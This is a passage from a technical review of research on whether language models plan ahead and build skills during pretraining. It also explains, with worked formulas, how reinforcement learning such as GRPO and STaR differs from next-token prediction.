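The team then suppressed these features and activated one for "green". This changed the final word when done at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. In a sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. The earlier words changed too. For example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is evidence of both forward and backward planning. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

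Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in the open Qwen-3 models, which they tested at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

The models were better at planning one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate a word such as "accountant". The largest model usually did so, while the smallest always produced "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely, and amplifying them helped when a model had failed. Next-token training can teach this kind of planning more easily than rhyme planning, because the future word affects the next token, while a rhyme word matters much less to the first word of its line.

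Claude and these Qwen models had further training after pretraining. But the Qwen-3 base models, which had only pretraining, were slightly better than the later-trained versions at choosing between "a" and "an", so pretraining alone can teach a model to anticipate a word. The later-trained versions were much better at choosing "is" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to the emphasis on mathematics in later training.

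They also suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan. During pretraining, the text supplies "an" even if the model would have written "a", so the mistake doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text and has to continue from the "a". They did not test this.

Size alone does not guarantee that a model has a plan affecting its output. *Where's the Plan?* compared probes with activation patching in three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. The positions where a plan had a causal effect depended on the architecture and scale, and a model did not necessarily have such positions even if a probe could read the future word well.

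### How far ahead does a plan reach?

Solving a math problem requires a plan that spans many sentences. In 2024 Ye and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial school math problems, many of which included quantities irrelevant to the answer. Before the model wrote its first step, probes could identify which quantities it would need.

Some of this information is useful immediately, because the first step should compute a quantity that the answer requires. The information about the other quantities becomes useful only later. As with any probe, the result doesn't establish that the model used the information the probe detected. The model was also trained on one narrow kind of problem, where learning such a plan helps.

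*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found differences between tasks when it measured how much information a model's activations carried about later tokens. On text generated by an artificial grammar, the amount fell steadily the further ahead the token was. On a path-finding task it remained comparatively high, even though the model was trained only to predict the next token.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for plans inside a chain of thought. They trained probes on 12 tasks to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning. They probed two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning to reason more directly.

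In one task, the models had to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt contained the whole sequence, so a model could in principle have computed the answer before writing anything. But probes on the smaller model predicted the answer only 51% of the time after it had counted the second-to-last digit, and 97% after the last one. This is a severe test, because a model that had counted all but one of the remaining digits in advance would still do no better than chance. Even so, when only one digit was left, the model had apparently not counted it in advance.

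On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes could partly predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. These early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it didn't write out any reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that early activations may hold a rough impression of the answer without the worked-out steps that lead to it.

The other probes also showed little long-range planning. The true token was usually among the probe's top five predictions for only the next two positions, except on tasks whose reasoning followed a regular pattern. The probes could predict the length of the reasoning on the digit-counting task, but on that task the reasoning simply gets longer as the sequence does.

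This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' result, since identifying which quantities to compute is different from computing their values. It also agrees with Kudo and colleagues' finding that models did most of their arithmetic as they wrote it out. A different probe might detect more, but these results give little reason to think that a chain of thought merely copies out a finished internal solution.

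### Look-ahead in a chess network

Looking ahead is more consistently useful in chess than in text. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The program normally combines this network with a search over possible moves, but they used the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. They selected puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not.

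Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a position in its input sequence. In a typical puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on the square where the rook will land. The researchers replaced the network's activations for that square with activations from a slightly altered board. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. Patching squares that were not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration had much less effect.

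A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that other preferences learned in training can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

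The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to predict the results of searches that an earlier model had carried out, rather than learning inside a closed loop itself. Prediction can therefore teach look-ahead when the targets come from a search, as they also did for AlphaGo Zero. Human text also contains the results of people's planning, but most of its tokens can be predicted without any planning.

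The comparison can't show that a loop is necessary, because Leela differs from a language model in too many other ways. It takes the whole board as input at once, and attention runs in both directions between squares. Its look-ahead happens across the layers of one forward pass, so it isn't an example of storing a result for a later word. Researchers could isolate the effect of the training data by training the same network on moves from human games and looking for the same signs of look-ahead.

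## Does training on text build new skills out of earlier ones?

Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so a model may be trained on a page of algebra long before it can add. If it still learns addition first, the order of the pages can't be the reason. One possible explanation is that being able to add makes algebra easier to learn. Iteration across weight updates requires earlier skills to help with later ones in this way.

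Gradient descent can work this way because the gradient for one part of a network depends on what the other parts already do. As a toy example, let $u$ be how strongly a network computes an intermediate result and $v$ how strongly it uses that result, and suppose the task needs their product to be 1. With the loss

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - uv)^2$$

gradient descent changes $v$ at a rate proportional to

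$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = u(1 - uv)$$

While $v$ is still 0, this rate equals $u$, so $v$ grows a hundred times as fast when $u$ is 1 as when it is 0.01. Similarly, a model may learn very little from algebra until it has learned to add from other text.

But a model could also learn addition before algebra simply because text contains more addition. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, describe an earlier hypothesis of this kind, in which models acquire separate skills in whatever order reduces the loss fastest, and no skill depends on another.

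### School skills from shuffled text

In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) took 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, from the Common Core, a US school mathematics curriculum. They wrote rules that generate new problems for each skill, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Then they tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

After 28,000 training steps, Pythia 12B did best at adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps it did as well on first-grade word problems, and around the middle of training it began to evaluate exponents, a sixth-grade skill. The final checkpoint scored at least 30% on only seven of the 44 skills. So the model learned something about squares and cubes while still scoring below 30% on many skills that schools teach earlier.

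Mishra and two colleagues also tested Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), many skills appeared in an order that correlated with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the training data were jumbled. But schools also teach easier skills first, so the match doesn't show that one skill depended on another.

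A model may also fail to build on a result it has just produced. Microsoft's phi-2 solved 57% of problems that required multiplying two fractions. When Mishra and colleagues asked it to multiply its correct result by a third fraction, it tended to return to the original fractions and multiply all three numerators and denominators at once. It got both the original problem and its follow-ups right only 8% of the time.

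Liu and colleagues designed 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks with known components, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tracked accuracy on these tasks over up to a trillion tokens of pretraining, in models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They counted a task as learned once a model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean the same order.

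In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. Part of this pattern comes from how appearance was measured. A model that gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right about 72% of the time, so it passes an 80% threshold later on the composite. The 54 cases also include composites that appeared at the same checkpoint as their components, and checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart.

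Agreement between models fell substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed threshold. They suspect this is because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being good at the task.

They also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop, using its similarity to other tasks in the model's activations. The predictions were fairly good, but their average error was 13.5 percentage points higher when they were based only on simple tasks. This might mean that composite tasks rely on a shared ability to chain operations, which no simple task requires. Or composite tasks may just be harder, so predictions based on simple tasks overestimate accuracy.

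The order of the training text seems to have little effect on the order of learning. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with up to a billion weights on 300 billion tokens in three deliberate orders, one of them based on the age at which people learn each word. The models went through the same phases as they did with randomly ordered text, and differed mainly in how long each phase lasted. This result doesn't show whether the phases depend on one another.

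### Following a mechanism from one task to the next

For stronger evidence of reuse, researchers need to identify a mechanism that a model learned for one task and then find it at work in another. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, did this with transformers that had only two layers. Each task gave the model a list of numbers and required it to update a running result with every number, writing each intermediate result as a token. In the parity task, the running result records whether the sum so far is even or odd. In the polynomial task, the model multiplies the running result $s$ by the next number $x$, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11:

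$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{11}$$

At every step, the model needs the previous result and the next number from the list. The previous result is the last token the model wrote. Attention in the first layer locates the marker at the end of the list, which lets the model work out how many results it has written. Attention in the second layer then fetches the next number from the corresponding place in the list. Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. The rest of the second layer calculates the new result, and only this calculation has to differ between tasks.

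Blocking attention to either the marker or the number reduced accuracy to nearly chance. The researchers then tested whether the mechanism transfers. Models trained only on parity needed about 1,000 passes over the training data to learn it. Models first trained for 200 passes on the polynomial task solved parity after fewer than 300 passes in total, using the iteration head they had already formed. Another model first learned to copy its input, then reached perfect accuracy on parity within 20 passes, even though the researchers updated only the part of the second layer that calculates the result.

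The toy example suggests why this helps. A model that can already fetch the right number gets a useful gradient for learning what to do with it. Cabannes and colleagues also suspect that parity is hard to learn from scratch because it has many possible solutions, which push the weights in different directions. The polynomial task has fewer solutions because its result depends on the order of the numbers.

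So next-token training can build one skill on a mechanism learned for another. However, the researchers chose which task came first and always included the intermediate results in the training sequences, whereas ordinary text comes in random order and often skips steps.

A test closer to ordinary pretraining concerns the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. If "Ana Ruiz" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit predicts "Ruiz" after the next "Ana". *What Survives the Reset* (2026) examines models trained on a small corpus before the main pretraining. The models formed this circuit in the first stage and reused it at the same attention heads during the main pretraining. A first stage on natural language lowered perplexity by up to 45%, measured ten million words into the main pretraining. Transferring only the induction circuit's weights was more than twice as effective as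 transferring the same number of random heads.

The advantage disappeared once a model that started from random weights had formed its own induction circuit, so the early circuit saved time but wasn't necessary. The circuit also did the same job in both stages, so this isn't evidence that the model built a more complex skill on top of it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a first stage on abstract data generated by simple algorithms also improves later pretraining on language, code and mathematics.

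Circuits may not last long enough for later skills to build on them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion weights, through about four trillion tokens of training. One task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to". From nine billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, the circuit for this task scored 50 to 70% on a measure of how necessary it was. After the model then trained on about 51 billion tokens of curated data, the circuit scored 9 to 13%. The model may have changed its method, or other components may have learned to compensate when the circuit is removed.

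*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes models that suddenly lose general behaviour during pretraining and just as suddenly recover it. It proposes that because a model has limited capacity, general circuits compete with shallow ones it learned earlier, and the most recent data determine which win. If this is right, a model can learn a general skill and later lose it for a while, so pretraining builds skills less steadily than it appears to when results are averaged over many tasks.

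### What a model takes from written reasoning

The corpus itself contains a great deal of finished reasoning. A model could memorise the solutions or learn the procedures behind them. To find out which, one could remove a document, repeat the pretraining and see whether the model's answers change, but this would be far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with influence functions:

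$$I(x) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

Here $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on document $x$, $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The term $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$ estimates how giving the document more weight in training would shift the model's parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta f$ converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

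The researchers ranked five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving linear equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample, and the answers to the intermediate steps were usually missing too. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. For most slope questions, the top 100 or so documents included several with a formula or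 code for calculating a slope.

This is good evidence against the view that the models had simply stored these solutions. Some of the overlap in influence may come from similar wording, since the models' answers to questions of one type look alike. But code, which looks quite different from those answers, was strongly overrepresented among both the documents that most raised an answer's probability and those that most lowered it. The estimates rely on many approximations, and the models could already answer the chosen questions reliably. Ruis and colleagues also found that procedures carried over only within one type of problem, so their results don't show that a model learns a general method of reasoning from text.

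### Chains that no document contains

A corpus doesn't have to contain a chain of reasoning for a model to produce one. Suppose that A and B often appear in the same texts, as do B and C, but A and C never do. If A is informative about C only through B, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The text provides evidence for both factors on the right but no direct evidence for the probability on the left. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman prove that going through B gives a less biased estimate of C than guessing C directly. The proof assumes that the variables form a chain and that the predictor's loss also pulls it towards giving every value the same probability.

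For example, suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, and B matches A 90% of the time, as C does B. A and C then match 82% of the time. A predictor with no evidence about A and C together will guess 50% if it estimates their match rate directly. If it has learned a match rate of 70% for each neighbouring pair, it can use B to estimate 58%, because A and C match when both pairs match (49%) or neither does (9%).

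The researchers then trained small transformers from scratch on ten simulated worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample listed only a few variables that were close together in the network of influences, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models estimated the probabilities for these pairs much better when they first generated other variables, which they chose themselves. In 70% of cases, the chosen variables captured all of one variable's influence on the other.

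Written steps gave no substantial benefit when each sample listed nearly all the variables. The method also didn't work when the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, because the models had no reliable links to chain together. With the right local samples, a model that wrote out steps came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw nearly complete samples, including the pairs withheld from the others, needed more than three times as much training to match that accuracy without steps.

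In this experiment, the model learned only the links during pretraining and chained them later, while generating text. Similarly, models could answer the two-step questions about separately learned facts when they wrote out the steps, but mostly couldn't otherwise. So the argument explains why a model trained only to predict can benefit from a chain of thought, but it doesn't show that pretraining itself is an iterated process. The simulated worlds also lacked the abstract ideas that people often use to decide what step to take next.

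### Learning to correct mistakes

People sometimes write down their mistakes along with the corrections, so text could also teach a model to revise a result. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes tests in which checkpoints of OLMo-2 models continued reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Even partly trained models sometimes reached the right answer despite the errors. With more pretraining, they did so more often, and they also pointed out more often that something was wrong. On one task, inferring what input a program had received, they began to point out errors before they could correct them, though both effects were small.

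Base models seldom reflect on their reasoning unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model did so in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The model's activations nevertheless differed between reflective and unreflective reasoning, so pretraining had taught it a distinction that rarely appeared in its output.

How often a model reflects is also a poor measure of how well it corrects itself. *First Try Matters* (2025) fine-tuned two models on solutions to 6,000 problems and varied the share of solutions that corrected a wrong answer. These solutions were no more useful for training than ones that confirmed an already correct answer. Training on more reflection mainly made the models' first answers more accurate.

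### A fact spread over many examples

Treutlein and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single training example contains. They fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city with an uninformative code name. One distance leaves a circle of possible locations, but several together identify the city as Paris. The model could then name the city and answer other questions about it, without writing out steps or having any of the distances in its prompt. Other models learned whether a coin was biased from individual flips, or worked out a function from its inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated rules.

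It might not involve much inference, because the model already knew roughly how far Paris is from other cities. Training may only have made the code name's representation resemble that of Paris, since this lowers the loss on every example at once. The model could then answer new questions with what it had learned about Paris in pretraining. This would also explain why the model had trouble with complicated rules, since it may have had no existing concept to link them to.

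Even on this account, evidence from separate examples accumulated in the weights, and the model could use the result for something new. Every distance pushed the representation of the same code name towards Paris. The invented facts about spouses and cities had no such common target, which may be why they did not combine.

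## What does a reinforcement learning loop do that prediction does not?

Pretraining moves a model towards existing text, while reinforcement learning moves it towards some of its own answers and away from others. The formulas for the two differ in only a few terms, so this section starts with those.

### Two gradients side by side

Let $q$ be a problem, $y$ a complete answer that the model writes, and $r(q,y)$ the reward for that answer. Reinforcement learning tries to increase the average reward:

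$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[r(q,y)\right]$$

A checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" has no gradient of its own. But the weights determine how often each answer comes up, and because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient of the average is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[r(q,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid q)\right]$$

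The training software estimates the policy gradient (a "policy" is a system that chooses actions) by sampling answers, working out the weight change that would make each one more likely, and scaling that change by the answer's reward.

Pretraining changes the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x)\right]$$

So next-token prediction is the special case in which the samples come from a fixed corpus and every sample has a reward of 1. The model learns from a constant reward only because the corpus differs from what the model would write. If it sampled its own answers and received 1 for each, the average update would be zero, because that update is the gradient of the total probability of all answers, which is always 1.

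*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the reward that would produce the pretraining update if the model sampled the next token itself. That reward is $1/P_\theta$ for the true token and 0 for every other token. A true token with a probability of 0.01 would get a reward of 100, but the model would sample it only once in a hundred tries, so the average update is the same as in pretraining. Wrong tokens get no penalty and lose probability only because the total has to stay at 1. The researchers also pretrained models with a small explicit penalty on unlikely wrong tokens, so a developer can penalise mistakes without a closed loop. But pretraining still provides no way to find out how the model's own answers would have turned out.

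### Eight attempts at one problem

In practice, developers seldom use the raw reward. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The policy gradient uses an answer's advantage in place of its reward. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about -0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

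Correct answers get more weight when they are rarer. A single correct answer out of eight would have an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each of seven correct answers. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all its tokens, because the reward doesn't indicate which of them mattered. Comparing several answers still picks out useful steps. Suppose two of the eight answers are correct, and both are among the four that begin by rearranging the equation. That opening receives a total advantage of 2 × 1.73 - 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, and the other openings together receive -2.31, although the reward depended only on the final answers. In pretraining, the target is the writer's next token, and each token has the same weight whether or not the solution depended on it.

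This way of assigning credit is noisy. It reinforces a pointless remark that happens to appear in both correct answers as much as the step that solved the problem, and only more samples can distinguish the two.

GRPO also limits how far each update can change the model. Clipping stops training from pushing an answer's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the answer was sampled. A second term penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy.

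### How the gains compound

With such a penalty, we can work out what an ideal update would do. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the objective for a problem as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(q,y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/c}$ and then rescales so that the total is 1. If $c$ is 1 and the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, this multiplies the odds of success by $e$, or about 2.72. If the new model then becomes the reference for another round, the odds grow by the same factor again. After $n$ rounds, the success rate $p_n$ satisfies

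$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = e^{n}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A model that starts at 1% reaches 2.7% after one round, then 7%, 17%, 36% and, after five rounds, 60%. If it starts at 0%, it stays there, because multiplying zero still gives zero.

Real training falls short of this because the model has to find correct answers by sampling. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of containing a correct one. If the success rate starts at one in a million, it passes 50% after 14 rounds under the formula, but the model would have to write about a million answers to get its first correct one.

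DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of the process at full scale. DeepSeek trained it from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without demonstrations. The reward was for giving a correct final answer (or a program that passed its tests) and for putting the reasoning between tags before the answer. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Every 400 steps, the latest model replaced the reference model.

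Accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also became longer, though the reward did not depend on length, and it more often rechecked its steps or tried another approach. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so not all of the change came from small gains accumulating gradually. The base model's 15.6% was also far from zero, the starting accuracy at which compounding fails, though it may never have solved some individual problems.

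### Is this just prediction on newer data?

Some researchers describe reinforcement learning as repeated next-token prediction on data that is continually replaced with better data. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method, *STaR*, that fits this description almost exactly. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of other problems. They discarded every attempt with a wrong answer and fine-tuned the original model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. The fine-tuned model then wrote the attempts for the next round.

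STaR is rejection fine-tuning in a closed loop. A single round would be an open loop, because the improved model would never generate training data. STaR answered 72.5% of common-sense questions correctly, about as many as a model 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned to answer directly.

The policy gradient explains why the method works. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong answers have a reward of 0, the wrong answers drop out of the formula, leaving only the prediction update on the correct ones. STaR only approximates this, because it uses the model's most likely attempt instead of a random sample and makes several updates on the same data.

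Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove the same equivalence for models that learn to find routes through a network of nodes. They also show that a model trained to its optimum on a fixed set of recorded routes reproduces how often each next node followed a given current node and destination. This training does not encourage it to combine parts of different routes into one that the data lack. Policy gradient training on the same problems did better, mainly because as the model improved, it found correct routes missing from the original data and then learned from them. On this account, the loop's advantage comes from fresh data rather than a different kind of loss.

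With unlimited fresh samples, and without clipping or the KL penalty, GRPO would move the model in the same direction on each problem as training it only on its own correct answers, even though GRPO also gives wrong answers negative advantages. This is because raising the total probability of the correct answers to a problem is the same as lowering the total probability of the wrong ones. The advantages would only change how much each problem counts.

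The equivalence doesn't hold for the small groups that developers use. Suppose a problem has many correct solutions and the model samples two of them. Training on those two takes probability from everything else, including the other correct solutions. A negative advantage lowers the probability of the wrong answers that were sampled, and some of that probability goes to correct solutions the model hasn't sampled.

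Ordinary prediction can't produce this second kind of update from any collection of text, because a text can't appear in a corpus a negative number of times. A prediction loss also can't fall below zero, whereas the loss on a negatively weighted answer keeps falling as the answer's probability approaches zero, which is one reason GRPO needs clipping.

Describing reinforcement learning as "prediction on newer data" also leaves out the checker. A model trained on its own answers without selection would not change on average, so anything it learns about correctness must come from the checker's selection.

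Learning from its own samples can also make a model's output less varied. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the variety of routes kept shrinking during policy gradient training, even after the model solved every training problem. The reward does not favor one correct route over another, but a route that comes up by chance is reinforced and becomes more likely to come up again. A KL penalty preserved more variety but lowered accuracy somewhat.

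### What the true prefix gives away

Errors accumulate when a model generates text from its own earlier output. Teacher forcing gives it little practice at recovering from them, because the training text was written by people, who make different mistakes. A reinforcement learning loop rewards attempts in which the model recovers from its own mistakes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan are more concerned that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict well in the first place. If a model predicts well but sometimes makes mistakes, software that checks its output and backtracks could still correct them.

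To show this, they designed a path-finding task. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph in random order. Several arms lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given node at the end of one arm. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to pick the right arm. It could do this by tracing the connections back from the goal, since only one path leads to the centre.

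During training, however, the model sees the true path up to the node it has to predict, so from the second step on, it only needs to look up which node follows the previous one. It quickly learns this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. After that, only the first step could still teach the model to trace the path back from the goal. That signal is very weak, because a method that gets four of five backward steps right usually picks the wrong arm anyway, so the loss doesn't reward partial progress.

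Models trained on 200,000 such graphs fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right arm about as often as chance, which is 20% of the time with five arms. GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, also failed, as did Mamba, which has a different architecture. When the researchers placed a model on a random arm, it almost always followed that arm to its end, even if the goal was on another arm. Models that had to write the path backwards from the goal learned the task.

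Researchers still disagree about how general the failure is. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that a standard transformer can represent a solution, but says it is an open question whether the model can learn one through teacher forcing. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective and argues that more data would not help.

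In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) used a setting closer to pretraining. They generated new graphs throughout training, up to 50 million, and applied the loss to the description of the graph as well as to the path. Under these conditions, next-token models learned the task, though the number of examples they needed rose steeply with the size of the graph. Models that could fill in the path in any order needed far fewer examples because they learned to start from the goal.

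Next-token prediction can teach this kind of looking ahead, but very inefficiently. A closed loop is one remedy, and predicting several tokens at once is another. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models learn the task when trained this way, which removes the shortcut.

A closed loop would not automatically solve the problem either. If the model must begin its answer with the first step, the reward indicates only whether it guessed the right arm, while the recorded text contains the right one. The loop could help if the model could write other things first and occasionally traced the path back from the goal before answering. Those attempts would succeed more often than guesses, so training would make them more common.

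### Rare long solutions

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, tested this mechanism on the parity task, in which the model has to say whether a list of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Their training data mixed short solutions, which gave only the answer, with long ones, which gave the running parity after each bit. The long solutions made up a share $p$ of the data. The researchers usually kept $p$ low because they assumed that the internet contains some careful solutions to hard problems, but not many.

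Short solutions are much harder to learn than long ones. Each step of a long solution combines the previous result with one more bit, while a short solution requires the parity of the whole list at once. Someone who knows 49 of 50 bits still has to guess the parity. Neural networks are thought to need exponentially many examples to learn to compute it in one step.

On 50-bit inputs, with a quarter of the training solutions long, a small transformer was still at chance after more than ten million examples when it always wrote its most likely next token (greedy decoding). When the researchers sampled from the model's probabilities instead, 25% of its answers were long solutions, all correct, and 75% were short guesses, half of them correct, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. Pretraining had therefore taught the model both the long method and how rarely it appears in the data.

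The failure of greedy decoding comes down to the second token. A long solution always begins with the value of the first bit, and a short one begins with the same value half the time by coincidence. Among all solutions that begin this way, the long share is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

When $p$ is 25%, this share is 40%, so the most likely second token ends the answer. The share exceeds one half only when $p$ is above one third. In the experiments, greedy decoding began to succeed at about that value of $p$.

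Suppose the model samples answers and trains only on the correct ones, as in STaR. This filter keeps all the long solutions but only half the short ones. The long share of the kept solutions is again $2p/(1+p)$, so one round raises it from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold. Each round doubles the ratio of long solutions to short ones, much like the factor of $e$ in the idealised update. A model that starts with 5% long solutions passes one third after four rounds.

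This is why the answers get longer. Long answers are more often right, so they make up a growing share of what the model learns from, even though length isn't rewarded directly.

The transformers' behavior matched this calculation. GRPO and other reinforcement learning methods took greedy accuracy from chance to 100% within a few updates, while answers grew from one token to 50. STaR became unstable when Tsilivis and colleagues sampled with extra randomness and rewarded only the final answer, which they attribute partly to the lack of negative rewards. For a simpler model made of linear predictors, they also prove that pretraining followed by STaR learns the task efficiently, provided long solutions are not exponentially rare. The number of STaR rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$.

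The result partly depends on how one measures ability. After pretraining, 16 random samples would contain at least one long, correct solution 99% of the time, so someone who picked the longest answer would not need reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changed the model's usual behaviour. With only 11 or 12 bits, pretraining alone eventually succeeded too, so the loop's advantage is that it needs fewer examples.

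Starting reinforcement learning too early in pretraining sometimes made the answers longer without making them correct. The same pattern was more extreme in multiplication. On five-digit numbers, reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from about zero to 100%, even when only a tenth or a quarter of the examples showed the working. On seven-digit numbers with working in a tenth of the examples, pretraining never taught the model the long method, so reinforcement learning could not amplify it.

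The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, with the reasoning removed from 95% of the solutions. Its accuracy plateaued below that of a model fine-tuned on complete solutions. Training with GRPO quickly raised accuracy to that model's level and then beyond it, and the later answers no longer resembled the solutions in the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was by then drawing on reasoning from its original pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning first recovered the reasoning that was rare in the fine-tuning data, and then reasoning from pretraining.

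### Answers the model almost never gives

All of this depends on the model sometimes producing good solutions before the loop begins. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why next-token prediction tends to ensure this. Let $P_D(y \mid q)$ be the probability of an answer in the training data. They measure how often the model underrates such answers by a factor of $N$ or more:

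$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim P_D}\left[\frac{P_D(y \mid q)}{P_\theta(y \mid q)} \ge N\right]$$

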